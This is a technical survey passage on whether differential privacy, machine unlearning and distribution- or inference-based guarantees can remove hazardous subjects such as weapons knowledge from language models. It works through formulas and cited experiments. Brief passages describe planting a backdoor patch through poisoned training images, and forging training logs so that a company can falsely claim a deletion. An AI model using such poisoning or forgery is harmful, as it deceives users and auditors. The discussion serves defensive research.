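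In Ganesh's experiments, with the settings of a common image-classification benchmark, the tighter method gave an ε that grew almost in proportion to the group's size, even when it was close to 50, while the looser formula's ε grew exponentially. In one setting, standard software gave an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, but his method still gave a finite one. A similar calculation for VaultGemma might well give a useful limit at 13 sequences or beyond. However, Ganesh treats kε, the group's size multiplied by the ε for a single example, as a lower bound on the group's ε at the same δ. For 10,000 of VaultGemma's sequences, that bound would be 20,000, which is far too large to protect a whole subject.

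A model may fail to learn a fact even when the privacy guarantee does not cover it, because the data's influence may stay well below the limit. VaultGemma answered only about one in nine TriviaQA questions correctly, although most of the questions probably concern facts supported by far more than 13 sequences. But a developer should not rely on this poor recall. It was a side effect of noisy training, it affected harmless facts, and Google hopes to reduce it as its methods improve.

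### Making the limit strict enough for a subject

A developer could try to avoid this problem by choosing a much smaller ε. Suppose 10,000 records teach a hazardous subject, and the developer wants them together to have no more influence than one sequence had in VaultGemma. The group's total ε would have to be 2, so each record's ε would have to be 2/10,000, or 0.0002. The developer would not need to identify these records, because the guarantee would cover any group of that size.

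But the same limit would apply to every other fact in the training data. With δ set to zero, which is known as pure differential privacy, the group formula says that m supporting records can raise the probability of asserting a fact to at most

P(assert with m records) ≤ e^(mε) · P(assert with none).

If the model would state a harmless fact 1% of the time without these records, and the developer wants it to do so 90% of the time, e^(mε) has to be at least 90. The number of records must therefore be at least

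m ≥ ln(90)/ε ≈ 4.5/0.0002 ≈ 22,500.

The same calculation requires only three records at VaultGemma's ε of 2. Using VaultGemma's δ instead of zero would add only about 0.00005 to the probability across 22,500 records.

Any private training method would need at least this many records, and a real one would need more. The guarantee also limits how much each record can change the probability that the model fails to state the fact, so that probability has to fall gradually from 99% to 10%. Together, the two limits raise the minimum to about 27,600 records. A noisy count with a suitable threshold would need exactly that many, so this is the lowest number any method could achieve for one fact under this guarantee.

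Most of the facts in TriviaQA would fall below or near this minimum. For a historical event with 5,000 supporting records, the model's chance of stating it could rise from 1% to at most 2.7%. A model trained this way might still learn the capital of France, but it would lack most of what people want from a general-purpose assistant. It might also learn the hazardous subject, if 50,000 records taught it and the developer had underestimated that number.

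Choosing a different group size would not help. To protect k records at a total ε of 2, each record's ε must be 2/k, and a harmless fact then needs at least 2.25 × k records to go from 1% to 90%. The model can't reliably learn any fact supported by k or fewer records, whatever k the developer chooses. The method could separate hazardous from harmless knowledge only if the hazardous knowledge were rarer than almost everything worth keeping. The chemistry and biology behind an obscure technical detail are not that rare, though the detail itself may be.

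*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea for deleting personal data, a "folklore" definition of deletion that requires differential privacy with parameters small enough to cover all the deleted users as a group. A data holder could satisfy this definition by publishing one result with that level of privacy and then ignoring every deletion request. Cohen and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive even for simple uses of data. For example, a service could not publish an exact sum, because one person's number would change it.

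Another option is to treat everything about a subject as one large record. Something similar already works for messages labeled by account. A service can treat everything from one account as a single unit, and Google recommends protection for each user in such cases. Text about a subject has no such labels. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) objects that secrets in ordinary language are not confined to one record, and that pieces of text revealing different secrets may overlap. The same is true of a subject such as toxicology, since one page may discuss how to treat a poisoning, how to prevent it, and how the poison works.

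### Protecting only flagged records

Models learn harmless facts less well under these schemes because the strict limit applies to all of the data. If someone could flag the records that teach the hazardous subject, the developer could apply the limit only to those records and train normally on the rest. Privacy researchers have developed several guarantees of this kind.

In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) flag individual tokens as sensitive. In the sentence "My ID is 123", for example, only the number needs protection. Their algorithm uses clipping and noise on flagged tokens and updates the model normally on the rest. They tested it on a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with every digit flagged. The model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts text better, was 61 without privacy, 306 with ordinary private training,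 and 160 with the selective method, at an ε of about 4.9 in both private cases. Protecting only the sensitive text avoided more than half of the increase in perplexity caused by ordinary private training.

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem closer to removing a subject, because one secret may appear in many records. Its example is a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own software and doesn't want every employee to be able to extract its trading algorithms. The company lists its secrets and marks which files contain each one. The guarantee limits how likely an adversary is to reconstruct a secret, given how likely they were to guess it beforehand.

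To achieve this without adding too much noise, Ganesh and colleagues reduce how often each secret appears in training. Their algorithm weights each file's chance of entering a batch so that no secret appears too often for its level of protection. In their experiments, this cut the noise by a factor of about eight and the model's error on new data by about 7.5%, compared with private training on the full dataset. A developer could in principle list a hazardous subject as a secret and mark every document that teaches it.

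Protection for flagged records becomes equivalent to removing them as ε approaches zero. Let F be a set of k flagged records, let R be the rest of the training data, and let A be the training algorithm. Suppose that adding or removing one flagged record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, with δ at zero. Applying this limit k times gives, for every set S of possible models,

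e^(−kε) · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[A(R and F) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[A(R) ∈ S].

As ε goes to zero, both e^(−kε) and e^(kε) approach 1. The probability in the middle then has to equal Pr[A(R) ∈ S], so the algorithm produces the same distribution of models as it would without the flagged records. The developer could get this result more easily by deleting F before training, which requires no noise or privacy accounting.

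There are good reasons not to delete personal data, since a hospital wants to protect each patient and still learn which treatments work. In a collection of documents about a weapon, however, the patterns that many documents share are likely to include the central steps for making it, and a moderate ε for each record would let the model learn those steps. To prevent this, the developer has to make kε small for the whole collection. Some of the flagged documents will also contain useful science, but the guarantee applies equally to that science and to the hazardous material beside it, so the model learns almost nothing from either.

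Privacy researchers have another reason not to simply delete sensitive records, because a record's absence can reveal what it contained. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis et al., 2017) gives the example of a building that tracks where people are but hides anyone in the smokers' lounge. If the system returns no location for Bob, anyone who knows the policy can work out that he is in the lounge. The paper's solution also withholds some harmless records at random, so that a missing record does not reveal that it was sensitive. It releases each harmless record with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is 63% at an ε of 1 and 9.5% at 0.1. At an ε of 0, the strictest setting, it withholds every record, not just the sensitive ones. A developer who removes documents about weapons does not need this protection, because it does no harm if people know that the documents are missing.

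All of these methods depend on correct flags. Ganesh and colleagues say that perhaps the most challenging part of using their method is defining the secrets and finding the records that contain them. This is harder for a hazardous subject, because a web-scale dataset has no file structure or project history to show where the subject appears. A hazardous document that nobody flags gets no special protection, and the model may memorise it during ordinary training.

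A developer could use ordinary differential privacy as a backup by deleting the flagged documents and then training privately on the rest, which would limit the effect of any document the filter had missed. Suppose the filter missed two sequences containing an obscure detail that the model would otherwise guess once in a thousand tries. Under VaultGemma's figures, the chance of the model stating that detail would stay below about 5.5%. If the filter missed four, those figures would give no limit, and private training would still reduce the model's accuracy just as much. Neither step would remove what the model could learn about the subject from ordinary textbooks that nobody had reason to flag.

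## Retraining without the data as the standard for forgetting

Deleting documents before training does not help a developer who has already trained the model. In that case, most researchers consider the documents forgotten if the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from a reference model retrained without them.

### Why researchers adopted it

Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget chosen data quickly and completely. Ginart, Guo, Neel, Sekhari and their colleagues proposed formal definitions within a few years. Cohen and colleagues group most of these definitions together because perfect retraining satisfies all of them.

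The standard is precise because it compares two distributions using two numbers. It also doesn't require the developer to list possible harms. When a patient withdraws her records, the developer doesn't have to guess whether her diagnosis, her postcode or the two together could hurt her, because a model that closely matches the reference retains almost no information from them. By contrast, a test such as WMDP covers only the questions that somebody thought to write.

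Retraining without the data is also a suitable standard for a person's deletion request. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, deletion may be enough to settle it. That complaint doesn't cover what the model may still infer about the person from data that other people agreed to share.

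For some models, researchers can prove that a method that takes little compute meets the standard. In the problems Neel and colleagues studied, the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and removing one record from many shifts that point only slightly. Their method starts from the old weights and runs gradient descent on the retain set. Each step closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the new lowest point. The method then adds enough noise to hide the distance that is left.

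This proof does not hold for neural networks, because their loss has many low points. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative called SISA, which splits the training data into separate shards, trains one network on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, a developer retrains only the network whose shard contained it. But developers have to plan for SISA before training, and cannot apply it to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

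Even for personal data, the standard has a weakness, because recomputing a result without one person's data can reveal someone else's. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a service that publishes the median of five salaries (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand), which is 40 thousand. If the person earning 60 thousand withdraws and the service recomputes the median, taking the lower of the two middle values, it publishes 30 thousand, which is the exact salary of someone who made no request. They also prove that for some tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one by one.

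### Fifty documents out of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 training documents contain a fact, and a developer puts 50 of them in the forget set. The other 950 remain in the retain set, so a model trained on it would learn the fact about as well as before. If 98% of models trained this way answer a question about the fact correctly, then a perfect certificate, with ε and δ both zero, requires the unlearned model to answer correctly with 98% probability too.

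A developer who wanted the fact gone might hope to do better than the reference, but the definition rules this out. Take S in the definition to be the set of models that get the answer wrong. Retraining produces such a model with probability 2%, so

Pr[the unlearned model is wrong] ≤ e^ε · 0.02 + δ.

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model can get the fact wrong at most 5.4% of the time, so a method that erased the fact would fail to meet the standard. Triantafillou and colleagues argue more generally that the unlearned model should get an example right if the retrained model does, because the aim is to remove only the knowledge that training on the forget set added.

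### Removing records and removing a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues explain the problem with two kinds of influence. A record's self-influence is its memorisation score, the difference it makes to whether the model gets that same record right. Its cross-influence, a measure due to Kulynych and colleagues (2025), is the difference it makes to another record. For records i and j, the cross-influence of i on j is

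Pr[the model gets j right, trained with i] − Pr[the model gets j right, trained without i].

If both kinds of influence are low, as for one of the many pages about Paris, deleting the record barely changes the model. If only self-influence is high, as for the page with the library's closing time, the model loses only what that record taught. If both are high, deleting the record also makes the model worse on other records. This might be true of the only grammar of a little-known language, since a model trained without it would probably do worse on other texts in that language.

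These scores measure the influence of one record at a time, and their sum does not give the influence of a group. Each of the 1,000 documents has a cross-influence close to zero on the others, because removing it leaves 999 in the training data. Removing all 1,000 could still leave the model unable to answer.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of simple shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect data deletion, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because it can learn from several other circles in the remaining data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. If the developer wants to remove the concept "being a circle or a star", the model should misclassify every circle and star, including those outside the forget set, and still classify every other shape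 correctly. The illustration assumes that a model trained without any circles or stars would fail on all of them.

The paper turns this broader goal into a definition. Let F_full be the full concept set, meaning every record in the training data D that teaches the concept, and let F be the part of it that the developer has. An algorithm U removes the concept if

U(A(D), F, D) is indistinguishable from A(D without F_full).

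For data deletion, the right-hand side is A(D without F). In both cases the algorithm receives only F, so to remove the concept it must generalise from the 50 documents in F to the 950 it lacks. Triantafillou and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for this kind of removal, by analogy with learning, which also generalises from examples.

A forget set that contains only some of the examples of a concept does not determine which concept to remove. Fifty documents about one nerve agent could represent that agent, chemical weapons in general, or a whole branch of chemistry. The algorithm would need some other information to determine how much to remove.

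Deleting a record and removing a concept differ most sharply when the model is differentially private. Deleting one record requires no change to the model, though deleting a larger set may, since the privacy guarantee weakens as the number of records grows. Removing a concept requires a large change, because the model learned it from many records and has to end up like a model that saw none of them. Differential privacy doesn't make that change any easier.

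How to test a method also depends on the goal. A common test of data deletion is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attack might find no sign of the 50 deleted documents even if the model can still answer questions about their subject correctly, so Triantafillou and colleagues consider it the wrong test for removing a dangerous behaviour.

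They also limit their definition to concepts that a model learns from some well-defined part of the training data. Their counterexample is edge detection, which a vision model could learn from many different images, so there may be no natural set to leave out. A fact about a named pathogen fits the definition fairly well. Skill at finding software faults, which attackers and defenders both use, is probably closer to edge detection.

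### Experiments with partly identified data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when a developer has found only some of the data whose effect must be removed. They altered the training data of image classifiers in two ways. In the poisoning test, they added a small white patch to 500 images, 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same label, so the model learned to give that label to anything with the patch. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each unlearning method a share of the altered images to unlearn, from 10% to 100%, and measured how accurately the resulting model classified new images of the affected kind.

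When the developer knew about all the altered images, retraining without them worked best. But retraining did nothing to remove the effect of the patch when the developer knew about fewer than 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, only 100 poisoned images remain in a training set of about 50,000. Methods that imitate retraining also did poorly on poisoning. In the confusion test, retraining helped more as the developer found more of the mislabelled images.

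One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the remaining data. It removed the effect of the patch when given only 10% of the poisoned images, but reduced accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another. It made no difference to the confusion between classes. Goel and colleagues found that the patch relied on a few weights with importance ratios as high as 800. In the confusion test no weight had a ratio above 200, which suggests that the confusion was spread more widely through the network.

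These experiments used small image classifiers, and success meant restoring the correct label, whereas a developer removing weapons knowledge wants the model to have no good answer. Retraining should still fail in that case, because the model would learn the unwanted knowledge from the remaining data. The success of dampening seems less likely to carry over, because knowledge of a subject such as virology is probably spread through a network more like the confusion between cats and dogs than like the response to one white patch.

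Goel and colleagues also assumed that the identified images were a random sample of the altered ones. A filter for hazardous documents finds those that look dangerous, so it tends to miss a different kind, such as a textbook chapter that covers the same step in passing. Goel and colleagues raise the possibility of using the known examples to search for the rest, but they cite results in learning theory suggesting that this may fail when the known set is small and the altered data are hard to recognise.

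### What deletion can deliver

Bogen and colleagues, who include *Descent-to-Delete* co-author Seth Neel, put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they apply it to retraining. Retraining removes the influence of records that someone can identify in a dataset, such as a scientific paper on designing viruses. It cannot target a pattern that the model learned across many records, such as how to make a toxic molecule, because no list of records corresponds to it.

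Removal concerns what went into the model, while suppression is an attempt to control what comes out of it, for instance with a filter. Neither can replace the other, because a filter leaves the training data's influence in place, and removing data does not ensure that the model will never produce something similar.

One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data include no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces a recognisable Mickey. The model could learn what he looks like from people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. This shows that a narrow forget set can miss much of the data from which a model learns a concept, but not that a model can reconstruct a concept after all such data have been removed, since pictures of Mickey remained in the training data.

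In an example more directly related to weapons, Bogen and colleagues say that formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from high school chemistry. No page of a high school chemistry textbook is dangerous, so a developer who deletes only dangerous pages would keep the whole book, and deleting all of school chemistry would remove far more than intended. They argue this without testing it on a model, and they note that a formula is a long way from a finished substance.

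They do see a use for deletion where the material itself is harmful, such as intimate images shared without consent or the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. In other cases, they doubt that controlling what a model contains can prevent misuse. A user may already have a recipe and need only one difficult step explained, or may paste the missing information into the prompt. Whether the answer is dangerous then depends partly on what the user already knows, and changing the training data cannot affect that.

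### Claiming to have used different data

Proving that a deletion took place is also a problem. A company that says it has retrained its model without your record could offer a log of the training run as evidence. The log would list the batch of records used at each step and the weights before and after, so that an inspector could repeat the steps. Thudi and colleagues showed how a company could forge this log. It could keep the old model and, in the log, replace each batch containing your record with one that doesn't contain it but would have changed the weights in almost the same way.

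Such batches are easy to find because each training step averages the gradients of the records in its batch. If individual gradients have a standard deviation of s, the average over b records has a standard deviation of only s/√b, so two large batches from the same source produce nearly the same step. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights from a forged step were a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded ones. An inspector has to allow for some difference because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

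Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company cannot prove it did not use a record by presenting the finished model or a log of its training. It can make auditable claims only about the algorithm it ran. They also call approximate unlearning ill-defined, because training with or without the record could produce the same weights. That objection goes too far when applied to the definition with ε and δ, which compares how likely each model is under a fixed training procedure. The forger chooses batches to match the old weights, while ordinary training draws them at random. Thudi and colleagues grant that certified methods give rigorous guarantees about the model, as long as somebody verifies that the company used them.

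*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier can easily detect current forging attacks, because the forged gradients do not match the original ones closely enough. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning, with defences against two published attacks. An auditor trusted by both sides could also watch the retraining. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) acknowledge this option but object that it adds complexity and does not settle whether the retrained model behaves as desired. According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), no verification method is yet both accurate and widely applicable.

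For widely attested knowledge, the redundancy that makes forgery possible matters more than forgery itself. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle from borrowed blocks. If two friends lend you identical blocks and one wants his back, you can give him the other friend's spare and leave the castle as it is. Documents that contain the same fact are much like identical blocks. If 1,000 documents contain a fact, an auditor could prove that 50 of them played no part in training, and the model would still have learned the fact from the other 950.

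### Putting the whole subject in the forget set

A defender of the retraining standard can reply that the definition needs no change because the developer chose too small a forget set. If all 1,000 documents go into the forget set, F and F_full are the same, and Triantafillou and colleagues agree that deleting the data and removing the concept are then the same task.

This reply assumes that the subject has a boundary. For a rare pathogen, a developer might be able to draw one that keeps most of biology. This is harder for chemical weapons, because the same reactions appear in work on medicines and pesticides. A narrow boundary leaves documents that teach the dangerous parts in the training data, while a wide one removes knowledge that many harmless users need. The retraining standard can't determine where the boundary should go, because a model can match its retrained reference perfectly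 wherever the developer draws it.

The developer also has to find nearly every document inside the boundary. A search that found 99% of 1,000 documents would miss ten, which was sometimes enough for BLOOM-176B to answer a question correctly. For a subject with 100,000 documents, a search with the same success rate would miss 1,000.

Unlearning also saves little computation when the forget set is large. If a developer uses SISA with 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining one network out of 20. If 50 documents are scattered at random, on average only one or two networks need no retraining, and with 1,000 documents, almost certainly all 20 must be retrained. The developer is then training a new model on data that exclude the subject, much as if they had filtered the data from the start.

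Even if the developer correctly decides which documents to remove, finds them all and pays for the retraining, the certificate establishes only that the model matches one trained without those documents. A model trained without them may still be able to infer what they contained from the rest of its training data, and neither ε nor δ measures whether it can.

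## Guarantees about distributions and inferences

Instead of a list of records, some formal guarantees specify a kind of text that the training data should not resemble, or a fact that nobody should be able to infer. Either approach might help when 1,000 documents teach the same thing, because neither guarantee automatically weakens as the number of records grows.

### Moving a dataset away from a subject

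Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, treat a subject as a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible text is to appear in writing about it. Call the unwanted distribution p₁ and the one worth keeping p₂. A developer deletes part of the training data, and what remains has some distribution p. The edit achieves (α, ε)-distributional unlearning if

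KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α (removal), and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε (preservation).

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution describes data from another. KL(p₁ ‖ p) is the average, over examples drawn from p₁, of the natural logarithm of the example's probability under p₁ divided by its probability under p. It is measured in nats and is zero if the distributions match. Here ε is a distance between datasets and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

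The trade-off is easiest to see with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, where the divergence is half the squared gap between their centres. Put the unwanted curve at 0 and the retained curve at 2, so that they start 2 nats apart. If the developer keeps only the retained data, the edited curve also sits at 2, which gives a removal of 2 at no cost. To reach a removal of 3, its centre has to move to √6, or about 2.45. That is 0.45 past the retained curve, which costs 0.45²/2, or about 0.1 nats of preservation. In general, the lowest possible cost is

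ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))², for any α of at least KL(p₁ ‖ p₂).

The cost depends heavily on how similar the two distributions were to begin with.

| Gap between centres | Removal at no cost | Removal at a cost of 0.1 | Cost of a removal of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.9 | none |

Apart from sampling luck, deleting unwanted examples cannot by itself move the centre past 2, because the remaining data is a mixture of the two curves. To move it further, the developer would also have to delete the retained examples that most resemble the unwanted ones, which for a weapons subject would be harmless documents about related science.

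### Choosing what to delete

Many unlearning methods need more computation as the forget set grows, so Allouah and colleagues look for a small set of deletions that achieves most of the effect. In the bell-curve case, their rule is to start by deleting the unwanted examples furthest from the centre of the retained data, because these pull the fitted curve away from that data most strongly. According to a simplified version of their bounds for two close curves, keeping the preservation cost to 0.01 requires deleting about 90% of the unwanted examples at random, or about 68% with the rule.

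They also tested selection on real data, using several scoring rules for each dataset. One set of tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with cats as the unwanted class. Another trained the model to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw collection of online comments, with comments containing certain profanities as the unwanted data. A third used text messages, with spam as the unwanted data. The table gives the share of unwanted data that had to be removed to reach a halfway target, such as halving the accuracy on cats.

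| Unwanted data | Deleted at random | Deleted by the best rule | Saving against random | Saving against deleting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve close to the retained one | 65% | 18% | 72% | 82% |
| Bell curve far from the retained one | 65% | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 cats | 80% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Spam messages | 90% | 75% | 17% | 25% |
| Profane Jigsaw comments | 100% | 85% | 15% | 15% |

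The savings on real data are much smaller than the best result on synthetic data, and they may be slightly overstated because the table shows whichever scoring rule did best on each dataset.

Halving a model's accuracy is also a modest goal. With full retraining, reducing accuracy on cats to 20% required deleting 60% of the cat images when the rule selected them, or 80% when they were selected at random. A developer worried about weapons would want much lower accuracy than that, and would probably have to delete nearly all the unwanted data. The rule also leaves behind the unwanted examples most similar to the retained data, which filters for hazardous documents also tend to miss.

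### Replacing distances with error rates

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, keep the same goal but define it through a statistical test. A tester sees one example and has to decide whether it came from the edited data or from the unwanted distribution. A type I error is deciding that an example from the edited data came from the unwanted distribution, and a type II error is the reverse. For each type I error rate, there is a lowest type II error rate that any test can achieve. Plotting these lowest rates against the type I error rates gives a curve, and a lower curve means the two sources are easier to tell apart.

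Removal requires the curve for the edited and unwanted data to stay below a chosen ceiling, and preservation requires the curve for the edited and retained data to stay above a chosen floor. In the earlier example, with centres at 0, 2 and 2.45, a tester who accepts a 5% type I error rate can reduce her type II error rate to about 21% when the alternative is unwanted data, but only to about 88% when it is retained data.

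For bell curves, the trade-off is a straight line. If Δ is the original gap between the centres in standard deviations, an edited curve that stays within ε of the retained one can be at most Δ + ε from the unwanted one. The example reaches this limit, since 2 + 0.45 = 2.45. Pandey and Kulkarni also work out the feasible region for other families of distributions, including the Poisson family, which describes counts such as the number of times a word appears in a text.

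Their definition also lets a developer combine a guarantee for text with one for images. For normal distributions, the joint distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. Two removal distances of 2.45 give a joint distance of about 3.46, and two preservation distances of 0.45 give about 0.64. The rule assumes that the text and images are statistically independent, but instructions and their diagrams are not.

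For random deletion and the distance rule, Pandey and Kulkarni can guarantee a removal of at most Δ − ε, compared with the ideal Δ + ε. With Δ = 2 and ε = 0.45, that is 1.55 instead of 2.45. They call the difference an "information-computation gap", a term other researchers often use for problems that seem to have no fast solution. Here it refers to the gap between the ideal and two simple procedures. Much of that gap arises because neither procedure deletes data meant to be retained, so a different procedure might narrow it.

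The two papers also differ on when selection helps. Pandey and Kulkarni find that, in one dimension, the distance rule gives a better preservation bound than random deletion only if the distributions are far enough apart and the developer deletes at least about half of the unwanted examples. Allouah and colleagues find the largest advantage when the distributions are close, both in their bounds and in simulations. Pandey and Kulkarni's newer result compares provable bounds, so it doesn't contradict the simulations, but it makes the theoretical case for selection less clear.

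### Distance between datasets and what a model can do

Both papers connect the distance to a trained model's performance. Allouah and colleagues consider an ideal predictor, one that has learned the edited data perfectly, and measure its loss, which is higher when it gives less probability to the right answer. They prove that its loss on the unwanted distribution exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

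α − KL(p₁ inputs ‖ p inputs).

The subtracted term is the part of the divergence that comes from the questions alone. Suppose every record is a question and its answer, and the unwanted distribution consists of a single question with its correct answer. After editing, that question makes up 1% of the records, still with the correct answer. The divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, which is more removal than in the bell-curve example. All of it comes from the question being rarer, so the guaranteed increase in loss is 4.6 − 4.6 = 0, and the ideal predictor answers correctly every time.

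Even if one counts the full 4.6 nats as extra loss, because a language model predicts whole texts, the model still answers a malicious user's question about the subject as well as before. The extra loss means only that the model is 100 times less likely to raise the subject unprompted.

The problem is worse for larger datasets. Suppose a billion documents remain after editing, 1,000 of them are drawn from the unwanted distribution, and none of the others resemble it. Then the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which would count as a very large removal in the experiments above. Yet 1,000 documents may well be enough to teach a fact, since BLOOM-176B sometimes answered questions that had only about ten relevant documents. A developer could require a removal above 18.4 nats, which would prove that fewer than ten of the billion documents came from the unwanted distribution. But to verify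 that number, someone would have to find the last few documents, which is the problem the developer started with.

The distance can also be small when the danger is large. If one essential number is deleted from each paper in a collection that describes a hazardous procedure, the text of the two versions is almost identical, but only the original contains the complete procedure. The error-rate definition guarantees only that some test can tell the edited data from the unwanted data. That test might rely on style or vocabulary, and the model could still have all its dangerous abilities.

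A subject can be written as a distribution in a loose sense, because any keyword list or classifier picks out some collection of text. Allouah and colleagues define their unwanted data this way, and both papers assume that somebody has already identified the unwanted examples. But such a distribution only describes what people write about a subject. A developer needs to know what a reader or a model could do after learning from that text, which depends on the rest of the training data.

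Under either definition, removing dangerous material does more damage to useful material when the two overlap, as the first rows of the bell-curve table show. In the Jigsaw data, deleting all the profane comments made the model much worse on the others, because profanity had helped it learn what a toxic comment looks like. The preservation condition limits such damage only on average. An average rise of 0.1 nats could mean slightly worse answers everywhere, or a rise of 10 nats on the 1% of questions that concern vaccine research. In the second case, the model would give the correct answers to those questions about 22,000 times less probability than before.

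Pandey and Kulkarni say that they select data and claim no formal deletion guarantee for a trained model. Even if the selection were perfect, removing the data's influence would still require retraining or an unlearning algorithm, each of which has the limits described earlier.

### Why protecting an inference requires assumptions

Privacy researchers instead defined the secret as a fact that someone might infer. Dwork had shown that no useful release can prevent every harmful inference, but her proof gave the adversary a specially prepared hint. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) proved a related result in which the adversary needs only the right beliefs about where the data came from.

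In outline, the proof starts with any secret yes-or-no question. If a release is useful, there will usually be two possible datasets, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no, that readers can tell apart from the release with, say, 95% accuracy. If these are the only two datasets that could have occurred, and they are equally likely, an adversary who knows this can only guess the answer before the release but will be right 95% of the time afterwards.

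A guarantee that makes no assumptions about the data has to cover that world, even if it is absurd. The only ways to avoid this problem are to make the release nearly useless or to rule out some worlds in advance.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala give a less artificial example. Bob lives with nine relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten of them have it or none do. A differentially private system reports the number of cases at their address with Laplace noise. If the reported number is 12, the odds that Bob is ill rise by a factor of e^(10ε), which is 2.7 at ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 at ε = 1. Differential privacy limits the effect of Bob's own record, but an observer can still infer his illness from his relatives' records.

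### Choosing the secret and the adversary

*Pufferfish* (2014), also by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, is a framework in which the data's owner states these assumptions openly. The owner first lists the secrets, in pairs that an adversary should not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob is ill" and "Bob is healthy". The owner then lists the ways in which the data might have arisen, which also serve as the beliefs that an adversary might hold. An algorithm M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every listed pair of secrets s and s′, every listed belief θ under which both are possible, and every set S of outputs,

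Pr[M(data) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(data) ∈ S | s′, θ].

An adversary who holds one of these beliefs and thinks the two secrets equally likely should end up with odds of at most e^ε to 1. Kifer and Machanavajjhala show that differential privacy is the special case in which the secrets concern individual records and the adversary believes the records are independent. When records are correlated, the two guarantees differ, because Pufferfish limits what an adversary can infer, while differential privacy limits only a record's causal effect.

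The secret can also be a fact about a whole group. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) defines two versions within Pufferfish. In one, the secret is a summary of a sensitive column in the dataset, such as the share of customers on low incomes. In the other, it is the corresponding feature of the population the dataset came from. In both, the adversary may know how the columns are related.

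Suppose a shop with 10,000 customers wants to publish how many of them bought a product, without revealing whether 30% or 40% of its customers have low incomes. Low-income customers buy the product 60% of the time, and others 20% of the time. The expected number of buyers is 3,200 if the share is 30%, and 3,600 if it is 40%. To hide this difference at ε = 1, the shop needs Laplace noise with a scale of about 400, whereas differential privacy would need a scale of only 1 to hide a single customer.

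A bigger dataset would not reduce the relative error. With a million customers, the two expected counts would be 40,000 apart, so the noise would also have to be 100 times larger. The typical error would stay at about 12.5% of the lower count, whereas the relative error from differential privacy shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If both income groups bought the product equally often, the shop would need no noise, because the count would reveal nothing about incomes. Protecting a secret requires more noise when the secret is more strongly connected to the information worth publishing.

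Distribution privacy, a closely related guarantee, hides which of two distributions produced the data from an adversary who may know both distributions exactly. Kawamoto and Murakami (2019) defined it in *Local Obfuscation Mechanisms for Hiding Probability Distributions*, and Chen and Ohrimenko (2023) applied it to entire datasets in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*. It can require less noise than group privacy because the noise has to cover only the change that the distributions make likely. In the shop example, moving 1,000 customers from one income group to the other could change the count by 1,000 in the worst case, so group privacy would need a noise scale of 1,000 instead of about 400.

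In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) ask when a differentially private algorithm, without any redesign, achieves the goal associated with Dalenius of limiting how much a release changes anyone's beliefs about a person. One of their results requires weak correlations between people's data. They record how much each person's data can affect the odds about every other person's data in an "influence matrix", and derive a limit from ε and a measure of the matrix's size. The limit loosens as the correlations grow, and when they are strong enough the result gives no limit. It therefore doesn't help with Bob's household, where one illness implies nine others.

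| Guarantee | Secret | What the adversary may believe | What the noise has to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One record | Anything | The largest effect of one record |
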